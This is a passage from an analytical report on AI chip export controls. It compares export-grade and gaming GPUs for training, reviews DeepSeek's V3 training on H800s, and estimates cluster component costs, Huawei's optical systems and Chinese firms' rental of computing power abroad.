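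Much of this uncertainty would disappear if inspectors worked inside the plants. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip from the fab onwards, much as Belfield's registry would, and halting production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. To stop a plant from hiding good dies among the failures, the inspectors would also have to count the failed dies and memory stacks and test some of them. A government could still divert chips before the inspectors arrived, though it would then have to keep its production and test staff quiet. Outsiders identified the TSMC dies and Korean memory in Huawei's 910C by taking one apart, but a hidden program would avoid that check by not selling its chips.

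## Can export-grade and consumer chips train a frontier model?

A barred buyer that cannot get enough H100s or domestic accelerators can still use two kinds of weaker chip. Nvidia built several slower versions of its accelerators to satisfy American export rules, and shops everywhere sell its graphics cards for video games. How well either kind trains a large model depends on which part of the chip is weak.

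### What Nvidia cut

The table gives Nvidia's peak figures for a single chip. The last column is the total speed of the links to other chips in the same server, counting both directions.

| Chip | Trillion operations a second, 16 bits | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 80 | about 2,000 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 80 | about 2,000 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |
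| H800 | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 |
| B300 | about 2,250 | 288 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

For the A800 and H800, Nvidia reduced the speed of the links between chips but left everything inside the chip that matters for AI unchanged. For the H20, it removed 85% of the H100's arithmetic capacity but kept the link speed and fitted faster memory. The H200 has no such cuts and differs from the H100 only in its memory.

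The B300 was the flagship of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper, the generation of the H100 and its variants. According to the Straits Times, the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's current Rubin family, so the B300 is no longer the newest.

### Why each cut hurts a different task

The H20 is weak at training because it does arithmetic at a seventh of the H100's speed. The same training run needs about seven times as long or seven times as many chips, and no programming trick removes the gap.

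Slow links hurt some ways of splitting a model among chips more than others. Dividing each multiplication among chips is the most demanding, because they must swap partial results many times in every pass through the model. An H800's processors would spend much of each pass waiting for data.

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a trained model runs, because the model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read all the parameters it uses from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, an H100 can read them about 48 times a second, so it can write at most 48 tokens a second for a single user. The arithmetic, at about two operations per parameter, uses less than 1% of the chip's peak speed. An H20 can read the same model 57 times a second, or 19% more, which is almost exactly the advantage over the H100 that IFP reports.

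The H20 loses this advantage when the input is long, because processing a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic and comparatively little memory traffic. Serving many users together also raises the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, because a single read of the parameters then serves all of them.

Training and running a model have also become less distinct. Developers now improve models through reinforcement learning, having them attempt large numbers of problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Generating the attempts is the same work as running a model, so a cluster of H20s could do that part of training while faster chips did the rest.

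Links between chips also matter for running the largest models. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the theoretical maximum speed for DeepSeek's own model, which spreads its parameters over many chips. Over an ordinary cluster network at 50 gigabytes a second, communication between the chips alone takes about 14.8 milliseconds per token, so each user can receive at most 67 tokens a second. In a Blackwell rack, which joins 72 chips at 900 gigabytes a second in each direction, the maximum rises to about 1,200 tokens a second.

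### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented large model trained on export-grade chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text using 2,048 H800s. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days.

Much of the saving came from the model's design. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Training took about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, V3's total was 3.7 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of Llama's.

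The design also required a lot of communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, and each token had to reach eight of those experts. Without the several measures DeepSeek took, these exchanges would have taken about as long as the arithmetic.

DeepSeek did not divide individual multiplications among chips, which avoided the traffic the H800 handles worst. It also restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crossed the slow network between servers once for each destination server, and faster links inside that server then passed it to the right chips. Zhao and colleagues put the usable speed at about 160 gigabytes a second inside a server and 40 between servers, so replacing network traffic with local traffic was worthwhile even on an H800.

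DeepSeek also used a scheduling method, DualPipe, that feeds two streams of data through the model in opposite directions, so that a chip can compute for one stream while it sends results for the other. The company says nearly all communication then took place during computation. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved part of the traffic and in theory doubled multiplication speed. The H800 rounds its running totals coarsely at 8 bits, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test, so the engineers moved those totals to a more precise part of the chip at regular intervals. In trials on smaller models, the training loss (the measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

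These workarounds used up computing power. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each H800's 132 processing cores, about 15%, for moving data. If that was the only penalty, 1.2 H800s would do the work of one H100 in such a run. Utilisation during the main run comes to about 39% of the chip's 16-bit peak, in line with the 35% assumed earlier for an H100 cluster. It is only about 20% of the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, so DeepSeek got much less than the full benefit of using 8-bit numbers.

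### What the reported cost leaves out

The widely cited figure of $5.576 million is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek did not rent the cluster at that price, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. Buying 2,048 accelerators in servers would cost about $72 million at $35,000 a chip, the price of the H100s in the Lui case.

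The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 look credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, slightly fewer than DeepSeek reported. So V3's final run did not need a hidden supply of faster chips, and it followed the usual relationship between computing power and model size.

The run was small by frontier standards, however. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Grok 4, released seven months later, is about 135 times V3's. At V3's efficiency, a run of that size would take roughly five months on 100,000 H800s, and DeepSeek's methods would have to keep working on a cluster 50 times larger. Zhao and colleagues designed the network for up to 16,384 accelerators, but say "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over two thousand.

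### What Chinese developers have trained since

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. According to DeepSeek, the larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token, and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. If the operations per token grew in line with the active parameters, the main run took about 10^25 operations, three times as many as V3. The 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis thinks High-Flyer owned could do that in about a month. The model's size is therefore weak evidence of which chips DeepSeek used.

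The direct claims conflict:

| Claim | Who makes it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwells to develop a coming model | unnamed sources of The Information, December 2025 | no documents made public |
| DeepSeek trained its next model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia | an unnamed American official, February 2026 | the official would not say how Washington knew |
| Huawei chips did some of V4's training | Huawei | Huawei sells the chips, and "some" could be very little |

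Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays the smuggling claim, in which dealers installed the chips in data centres in countries where the sale was legal, waited for equipment companies to inspect them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) carries the official's account, and GDN Online reported the Huawei statement. V4's technical report names both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), but only as hardware on which DeepSeek had checked its method for distributing experts.

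In November 2026, a study covered in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips. Such patterns are plausible because Blackwell chips handle some low-precision numbers differently from older chips. But a Blackwell rented lawfully in Malaysia would presumably leave the same patterns as one smuggled to Inner Mongolia, so they could show which chip a developer used without showing a breach of export rules.

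Evidence for training on Chinese chips is growing but still thin for the largest runs. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan said it had trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*. That would be the largest cluster of Chinese chips to have produced a model, but the claim is Meituan's own. A Huawei-led group also reported adjusting all the parameters of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The group's paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), concerns post-training, in which developers refine a model that has already learned from its main body of text. Post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek's V3.

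DeepSeek still trains on Nvidia hardware. According to Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*, which cites Bloomberg, the company explored training on Huawei chips but plans to use its 160,000 Ascend 950DTs only to run models. IFP reports that DeepSeek once failed to complete a training run while under pressure from Beijing to use Huawei chips.

The case for the H20 as a training chip rests on Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train. Tencent's published code mentions H20s, but the instructions cover only fine-tuning, a late and much smaller stage of training. IFP calculates that a cluster of 2,700 H20s would have needed four to nine months to train the whole model. Tencent may have had more H20s than that, or it may have used other chips for the main training run.

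No comparable public record exists yet for the H200, but it should be the easiest of these chips to use. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Several of them each received about 10,000 H200s, enough to perform about 10^26 operations in 300 days at V3's efficiency, or a fifth of Grok 4's estimated total.

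A company with enough H200s could match an American cluster, but at a higher price. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates the extra cost at about 50% compared with B300s if both use 8-bit arithmetic. A B300 server using 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips don't support, is nearly seven times as fast as an H200 server. Industry experts told IFP in late 2025 that no leading developer was yet taking advantage of that speed for training.

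Nvidia claims a much larger gap for running models, saying its 72-chip Blackwell rack delivers 30 times the H200's performance per watt on V4-Pro. IFP examined an earlier claim of a thirtyfold per-chip advantage and found that most of it came from comparing 4-bit with 8-bit models, choosing a task that suits 72 linked chips, and ignoring price. IFP's own estimate ranges from rough parity per dollar on many tasks to a fivefold Blackwell advantage on large mixture-of-experts models that must respond quickly. IFP favours tight controls, which gives it a reason to stress how good the H200 is, but its method is much more transparent than Nvidia's.

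### Consumer graphics cards

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, does about 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a third as many as the H100. It exceeded the American performance limit for exports to China, so Nvidia sold a slightly slower version there, the 4090 D.

Its other features suit a desktop computer better than a cluster. It has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. It has no dedicated link to other cards, so data must travel over PCIe, the general-purpose connection inside a computer, at about 32 gigabytes a second in each direction, compared with 450 over an H100's links. The standard cooler is at least three slots thick and blows hot air around the inside of the case, so eight cards will not fit or stay cool in an ordinary server. Nvidia's licence for its gaming drivers also forbids use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. This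 deters cloud companies that depend on Nvidia's goodwill, but a program already evading export controls would have no reason to comply.

Chinese workshops get around two of these limits by rebuilding the 4090. They move its processor to a new circuit board with 48 gigabytes of memory and fit a slim cooler that pushes air out of the back, as server cards do, but the rebuilt card still lacks fast links to other chips.

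Running a large model can require only one consumer card. Zhao and colleagues report that the KTransformers software can run the whole of V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server that costs about $10,000 and contains one such card. Most of the model sits in the server's ordinary memory. That speed is enough for one person but far too slow for a service with many users.

People have long trained small models on gaming cards. Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues used two of them to train AlexNet, the image classifier that began the current wave of AI in 2012, in less than a week. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the model, so they put half on each and exchanged data between the cards only at certain layers. DeepSeek solved a similar problem 12 years later with a thousand times as many chips. But every large model discussed above was trained on data-centre accelerators.

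On paper, gaming cards could have trained V3, but with almost no margin for the delays that real networks add. Matching the arithmetic speed of 2,048 H800s would take about 6,100 RTX 4090s. Because each 4090 is slower, it would need only a third as much traffic as an H800 to stay equally busy. But without fast links inside the server, up to twice as many copies of each token would have to travel over the network. Each card would therefore need about 27 gigabytes a second, just under the 4090's peak PCIe speed.

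### How many weaker chips replace one H100

The next table shows the H100's peak figures divided by those of each weaker chip. The V100 is Nvidia's 2017 data-centre chip, which IFP says needs no export licence for China.

| Chip | Chips per H100, training arithmetic | Chips per H100, running models | Power to match one H100's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 kW |
| H800 | 1 to 1.2 | 1 | 0.7 to 0.8 kW |
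| H200 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 kW |
| RTX 4090 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.4 kW |
| A800 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 kW |
| H20 | 6.7 | 0.8 | 2.7 kW |
| V100 | 7.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 kW |

The middle column compares only memory bandwidth, so it overstates the H20's relative performance when prompts are long. The power figures cover only the chips. According to IFP, an eight-chip H200 server can draw 10.2 kilowatts, nearly twice what its H200s use.

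The counts are also minimums for training, since more chips have to exchange more data. Larger clusters stop more often because of faults. If each accelerator had a fault serious enough to stop a run once every 50,000 hours on average, a cluster of 2,048 would stop about once a day, and the 13,700 H20s needed to match its arithmetic speed would stop about every three and a half hours. Each time, the engineers would have to restart from the last saved copy of the model.

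Floor space grows in proportion to the number of servers. IFP estimated that 2,700 H20s would fill 85 racks and, with aisles, take up about 200 square metres. At that density, 100,000 H100s would need about 7,500 square metres. The 670,000 H20s needed to match them would take up about 50,000, and the chips alone would draw 270 megawatts, compared with 70 for the H100s.

### The trade-off for a hidden program

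A barred buyer can cover these multiples by spending more, but they would make a hidden program easier to detect. H800s and H200s would add almost nothing to its footprint, but they would have to come through the same traceable channels as H100s. Training on H20s would take four times as much electricity.

Gaming cards are hard to trace because shops have sold huge numbers of them, many to individuals, and neither the maker nor the shop keeps a useful list of owners. A program could buy 6,100 of them in small lots, but collecting them from hundreds of sellers would take a lot of help, and any workshop would notice an order for that many rebuilt cards. The finished cluster would draw about 5 megawatts if its servers added as much overhead as IFP's. That is roughly twice the draw of 2,048 H800s and as much as many factories use.

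A program like that would still be trying to repeat a run from 2024, and it would need engineers who could do what DeepSeek's did. DeepSeek has published its trained models and some of the software it wrote for V3's communication, which would help. A hidden program could also download V4-Pro and use its chips only for post-training, as the Huawei-led group did with 1,000 Ascends. It would then not need to do the main training run or build a cluster for it.

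## What does a cluster need besides the accelerators?

An accelerator needs a server to feed it data, links to other accelerators, electricity and a way to shed heat. Together these cost more than the accelerators. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), the investment firm Bernstein estimated that a data centre built from Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators, costs about $5.9 million per rack, and that the accelerators make up 39% of that.

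### The parts and who makes them

*GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024) describes a GB200 rack with 18 compute trays, each holding four accelerators and two host processors, which load data and hand out work. Nine more trays hold the switches for NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between accelerators. The 5,184 copper cables between the accelerators and these switches let any of the 72 chips send data to any other at full speed.

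A slower network joins the racks, using either Ethernet, the standard for ordinary data centres, or InfiniBand, a supercomputer standard that Nvidia dominates. Copper carries signals at these speeds for only a few metres, so longer connections use optical transceivers, plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. Storage drives hold the training data and saved copies of the model. Transformers lower the voltage of the grid supply, and battery units called uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) cover short power cuts. An NVL72 draws about 120 kilowatts, three times as much as a dense rack of air-cooled H100 servers, so liquid has to carry the heat away.

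| Part | Main suppliers | Under US chip rules | Made in China | Does a large order stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host processors | Nvidia, Intel, AMD | mostly no | yes, by Huawei and others | no |
| Server boards | Supermicro, Dell, Foxconn | if they carry controlled chips | yes | only with accelerators |
| Links within a rack | Nvidia; Amphenol for connectors | when sold in a controlled system | Huawei has its own | yes, they have one use |
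| Network between racks | Nvidia, Broadcom | mostly no | yes | InfiniBand more than Ethernet |
| Optical transceivers | Innolight, Eoptolink, Fabrinet | mostly no | yes, in bulk | only in tens of thousands |
| Storage | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | mostly no | yes | no |
| Liquid cooling | Vertiv, Schneider Electric | no | yes | yes, at 120 kW a rack |
| Transformers and UPS | Schneider Electric, Eaton, Vertiv | no | yes | shows the size of the site |

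The American chip rules do not restrict most of these parts unless they come inside a computer with controlled accelerators. Separate rules restrict particular firms. Huawei has been on the Commerce Department's blacklist since 2019, according to Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling*, and needs a licence for nearly any American product. Other Chinese companies can usually import an ordinary switch or cooling unit openly.

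Nvidia itself depends partly on Chinese firms for optical transceivers. Two of the three suppliers that Patel and colleagues name, Innolight and Eoptolink, are Chinese, though their modules rely on signal-processing chips from the American firms Marvell and Broadcom.

### A bill of materials for 10,000 accelerators

Ten thousand Blackwells would fill 139 NVL72 racks. Bernstein's figures give the following costs, rounded to the nearest few million dollars.

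| Item | Quantity | Share of cost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 10,008 | 39% | $320 million |
| Host processors | 5,004 | 3% | $25 million |
| All networking | see below | 13% | $107 million |
| Storage | about 280 petabytes | 1 to 1.5% | $8 to $12 million |
| Generators | not given | 6% | $49 million |
| Transformers | not given | 5% | $41 million |
| UPS | not given | 4% | $33 million |
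| Cooling | not given | 4% | $33 million |
| Building, other equipment and the rest | not given | about 25% | about $200 million |
| Total | 139 racks | 100% | about $820 million |

Other estimates give a similar total cost. The racks would draw about 17 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which comes to about $760 million. The whole site needs more electricity than the racks alone. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter power* multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover everything else, which gives about 30 megawatts at full load if each chip is rated at 1.2 kilowatts.

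The networking cost is the least certain. *InfiniteHBD* (2025), a paper on optical networks for AI clusters, prices an NVLink switch at $28,000 and each copper cable at $35.60. At those prices, the 18 switches and 5,184 cables in one rack would cost about $690,000, nearly as much as Bernstein's estimate for all the networking. The cables alone come to about $2,600 per accelerator, yet Patel and colleagues call an estimate of $3,000 for these links far too high. Their figures are based on what Nvidia pays its suppliers, while those in *InfiniteHBD* look more like retail prices, which are closer to what a smuggler's customer would pay.

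### What happens if the network is a generation older

The network between racks is the part that a barred buyer could most easily save money on or find second-hand. Nvidia's H100-era network cards carry 50 gigabytes a second per accelerator, and their successors carry 100. The slowdown from halving the speed depends on how long the chips spend exchanging data in each training step and on whether they can compute at the same time. The table covers both extremes, from no overlap, where a step lasts as long as the computation and the exchange combined, to full overlap, where it lasts as long as the slower of the two.

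| Exchange time on the newer network, compared with arithmetic time | Longer step on the older network, no overlap | Longer step, full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | none |
| 25% | 20% | none |
| 50% | 33% | none |
| 100% | 50% | 100% |

DeepSeek's scheduling put V3 close to the last column, so skilled engineers could lose little unless exchanging data takes more than half as long as the arithmetic. American buyers faced the same problem. Patel and colleagues expected all the first GB200 racks to ship with H100-generation network cards because the new cards were not ready. The 72-chip rack also reduces the loss, since traffic that once crossed the slow network can stay inside the rack.

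An older network also takes more equipment. An H100-era InfiniBand switch has 64 ports. If every accelerator must be able to send at full speed to every other, two layers of these switches can connect at most 64 × 64 ÷ 2 = 2,048 accelerators. SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* finds that cluster costs rise linearly up to exactly this size. Connecting 10,000 accelerators takes a third layer, which brings the total to about 780 switches, and roughly 35,000 transceivers if every link is optical. Newer switches have 144 ports and can connect up to 10,368 accelerators in two layers, so 10,000 accelerators would need only about 210 switches. A buyer could use fewer switches of either kind by accepting slower links between distant racks.

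### Why whole racks are harder to smuggle

An eight-chip server is a complete unit, with its accelerators and the switches that connect them on one board, and it runs in an ordinary air-cooled data hall. The smugglers in the Supermicro case allegedly only had to move such servers into plain boxes.

An NVL72 holds its switches and accelerators in separate trays, so a single compute tray removed from the rack has four accelerators with no fast link to one another. To use the machine as designed, the buyer has to bring in all 27 trays and the cabling, reconnect them without damaging the connectors, and supply liquid cooling and 120 kilowatts to one spot. Patel and colleagues expected most lawful customers to choose a version that splits the 72 chips between two racks of about 66 kilowatts each, although it uses twice as many switch chips, because their buildings could not handle the single rack.

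Nvidia's Jensen Huang has cited the weight of a GB200 rack, about two tons, as a reason the racks could not reach China, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB200 AI servers smuggled into China, despite their two-ton weight*. Weight is the weakest of the obstacles, since freight companies move heavier machines every day, and there are signs that a few racks did arrive. A distributor told the Financial Times that it had sold ten, according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. The price was close to 40 million yuan (about $5.6 million), presumably per rack, since that amount for all ten would be far below what the hardware costs. That works out to about $78,000 per accelerator. Dealers were selling eight-chip B200 servers for $420,000 to $490,000 at the time, according to DIGITIMES, or $52,000 to $61,000 per accelerator.

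The only evidence for the ten racks, which hold 720 accelerators, is the claim of a dealer who had goods to sell. The same report quotes industry insiders who say buyers favoured the B200 partly because it is easier to maintain. Unnamed sources in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* likewise say smugglers and their clients prefer eight-chip servers, which are smaller and easier to move. Nvidia says it has seen no evidence of the smuggling scheme those sources describe. The best-documented Chinese use of GB200 racks involved no smuggling. An Indonesian telecoms company bought 32 racks, with 2,304 accelerators, and a Chinese start-up rented them, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

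The industry is moving towards rack-scale machines. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) lists such systems from Amazon, AMD and Google as well as Nvidia. Foxconn puts the price of a rack of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at about $9.1 million, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. If chip designers stopped selling eight-chip servers, smugglers would have to handle far fewer and far larger items, and sellers could check that each buyer's building has the necessary cooling and power before shipping. While both are on sale, the racks mostly push smugglers towards the eight-chip servers.

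### Huawei's answer: more chips and more optics

Huawei's individual chips cannot match Nvidia's, so it links many more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, 12 for the accelerators and 4 for switches. The links are optical, and Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, count 6,912 transceivers, or 18 for every accelerator.

Nvidia considered optical links for the NVL72 and rejected them. They would have needed 648 transceivers and about 20 kilowatts more power, and would have added about $2.2 million to the price of each rack at Nvidia's usual margin. Copper avoids that cost but forces all 72 chips into one very hot rack. Huawei pays for optics, so it can spread its machine across racks that average about 35 kilowatts, which many existing data halls can cool.

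The optics appear to work. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an accelerator loses less than 3% of its bandwidth when it communicates with one in another server instead of its own. It also reports 1,943 tokens a second per accelerator when the system wrote answers with DeepSeek's R1 model, against the 1,850 that DeepSeek averages on an H800. Most of the researchers work for Huawei, and they compared a controlled test with an average from DeepSeek's live service, so the result supports rough parity at best. The test also covered only running a model, where the 910C's large memory helps most.

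| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Computing power at 16 bits | about 300 H100e | about 180 H100e |
| Power draw | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Power per H100e | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW |
| Hardware price | about $8 million | about $3.4 million |

The power figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and the price of Huawei's system comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. By these power figures, Huawei's system uses 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia's rack for the same amount of computation. Patel and colleagues put the ratio at 2.5 because they assume the Nvidia rack draws a little less power.

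It would take 84 CloudMatrix systems to match the 139 Nvidia racks in the bill of materials, which provide about 25,000 H100e. The CloudMatrix systems would fill more than 1,300 racks, contain about 580,000 transceivers, draw 47 megawatts instead of 20 and cost about $670 million instead of $470 million. Patel and colleagues argue that the extra power hardly matters in China, which since about 2011 has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire American grid.

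Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950, links 8,192 chips across 160 cabinets at full size and covers about 1,000 square metres, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. Huawei's product page lists a maximum of only 1,024 chips. It rates each 64-chip cabinet at about 100 kilowatts and 31 × 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits, which works out to 3.2 kilowatts per H100e. The 100 kilowatts may be the cabinet's maximum draw rather than its normal use, but nothing in the specifications suggests that Huawei is closing the efficiency gap. The cabinets are also liquid-cooled and weigh 1,700 kilograms each, so Huawei is losing some of the advantage of spreading its machines out.

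### Which parts hold back which buyer

A Chinese company barred from buying accelerators can still get most of the other parts it needs. It can buy host processors, Ethernet switches, transceivers, cooling and transformers at home, and most of them abroad as well. The exception is NVLink and its switches, which Nvidia sells only for its own systems, so a buyer who cannot get a complete Nvidia server or rack cannot assemble one from parts. Huawei has developed its own links for its chips, but they do not help a buyer with loose Nvidia cards. Russia or Iran would have to import many more of the other parts, though Chinese firms make nearly all of them.

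A hidden program's orders for ordinary parts can expose it. Transformers for 30 megawatts could also serve a factory, and five of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems use 35,000 transceivers, so a government with a large data-centre industry could hide both among its normal purchases. Cooling for 120 kilowatts a rack is harder to hide because it has almost no use outside AI. A program that wanted unremarkable orders would choose air-cooled eight-chip servers and Ethernet, and accept slower links between its chips. Huawei's optical systems would suit it badly because they need far more transceivers and more than twice the electricity.

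Splitting the cluster among several buildings would make each site's orders smaller, but the links between buildings would need longer-range transceivers. SemiAnalysis' *100,000 H100 Clusters* reports that transceivers with a range of 500 metres to 2 kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much as short-range ones, and that those for longer distances cost more than ten times as much. A government could afford that for a modest number of links. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect a party breaking an agreement to spread a large training run over many small sites, perhaps of about 5,000 chips each. They therefore advise inspectors to track the chips themselves rather than count on finding the data centres.

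## Can rented computing abroad replace imported chips?

A company that rents computing power sends its data and programs over the internet to a data centre that someone else runs, and pays by the hour or under a contract that can last for years. The cloud provider that sells this service buys, connects, powers and repairs the accelerators, so the customer never takes delivery of the hardware. Until November 2026, Chinese AI companies could rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. They probably got at least as much computing power this way as they did from smuggling.

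### Who rents, and from whom

The simplest arrangement is an ordinary contract with a foreign provider. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s (roughly 37,500 H100e), according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. That is $80,000 per B200. Chinese dealers were selling smuggled B200s for $52,000 to $61,000 each in 2025, and buyers also had to provide a building, electricity and technicians. If Tencent's contract runs for several years, the company may be paying little more than it would to buy and run smuggled chips.

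A customer that would fail a provider's checks can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller. TechRadar's *Banned Chinese firms are simply renting US cloud tech* relays an early Financial Times report that Chinese AI groups under American sanctions were using intermediaries to access American chips. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted technology through cloud services in third countries. Tang and Tran write that some of these customers hid their identities behind intermediaries in countries with permissive rules.

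In the largest deals, the Chinese customer commits to renting most of a new data centre, and a local company relies on that commitment to borrow money and buy the chips. The Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity planned for Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has the best-known arrangements of this kind. The cloud company Aolani has leased it H100 servers in Malaysia since February 2025 and later added a deal for Blackwell chips, according to *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026). ByteDance also uses a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor with the American company Oracle. Megaspeed, the suspected diversion front, and the Indonesian telecoms company with 32 Blackwell racks also had Chinese customers.

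### How much Chinese firms rent

No provider publishes how much computing power it rents to Chinese firms. In a 22 May post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated the total at between about 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure includes all AI chips sold except those that Chinese firms could not be renting.

| Step | H100e left |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025 | about 20 million |
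| Without sales to China and to firms that do not rent out computing | about 16 million |
| Without capacity that cloud providers have set aside for American AI developers | about 11 million |
| After sorting through buyers that Epoch AI does not identify | about 9 million |

The upper figure of 9 million H100e is the capacity on the market, so Chinese firms could be renting that much only if nobody else were renting any. The lower figure adds up the rentals that journalists have reported, so it leaves out any they missed. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000 if the reports are accurate. It could be lower, since reports often give the planned size of a cluster rather than the part already running.

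ChinaTalk's separate estimate is about 1.03 million H100e, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It set a plausible size for each known cluster, then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The multiplier is a guess, like the detection rate in the smuggling estimates. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

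Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated that Chinese companies would need about 2.8 million H100e to train and serve their models. Subtracting ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million H100e inside China leaves about 1 million for rentals, or about 800,000 with Epoch AI's higher figure for smuggled chips. Corvino describes his estimate as mostly guesswork, so its agreement with King and ChinaTalk is only mildly reassuring.

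IFP expected remote access to supply about 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later, with three-quarters of that remote computing in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. It made that forecast in October, before the American rule that now restricts these rentals. If ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China is right, King's lower figure would be 27% of the total and ChinaTalk's own figure 36%.

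Chinese firms seem able to use rented chips abroad for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that large runs are feasible because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre. That delay seems unlikely to prevent them, because the accelerators exchange data with one another inside the same site, and the engineers in China only send instructions and receive results. A more plausible obstacle, raised in a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article, is that Chinese law restricts sending users' data abroad.

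### What American law now says

For years the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Many companies therefore read the October 2023 ban on exports "for an entity" based in China as limiting who could own the chips but not who could rent them.

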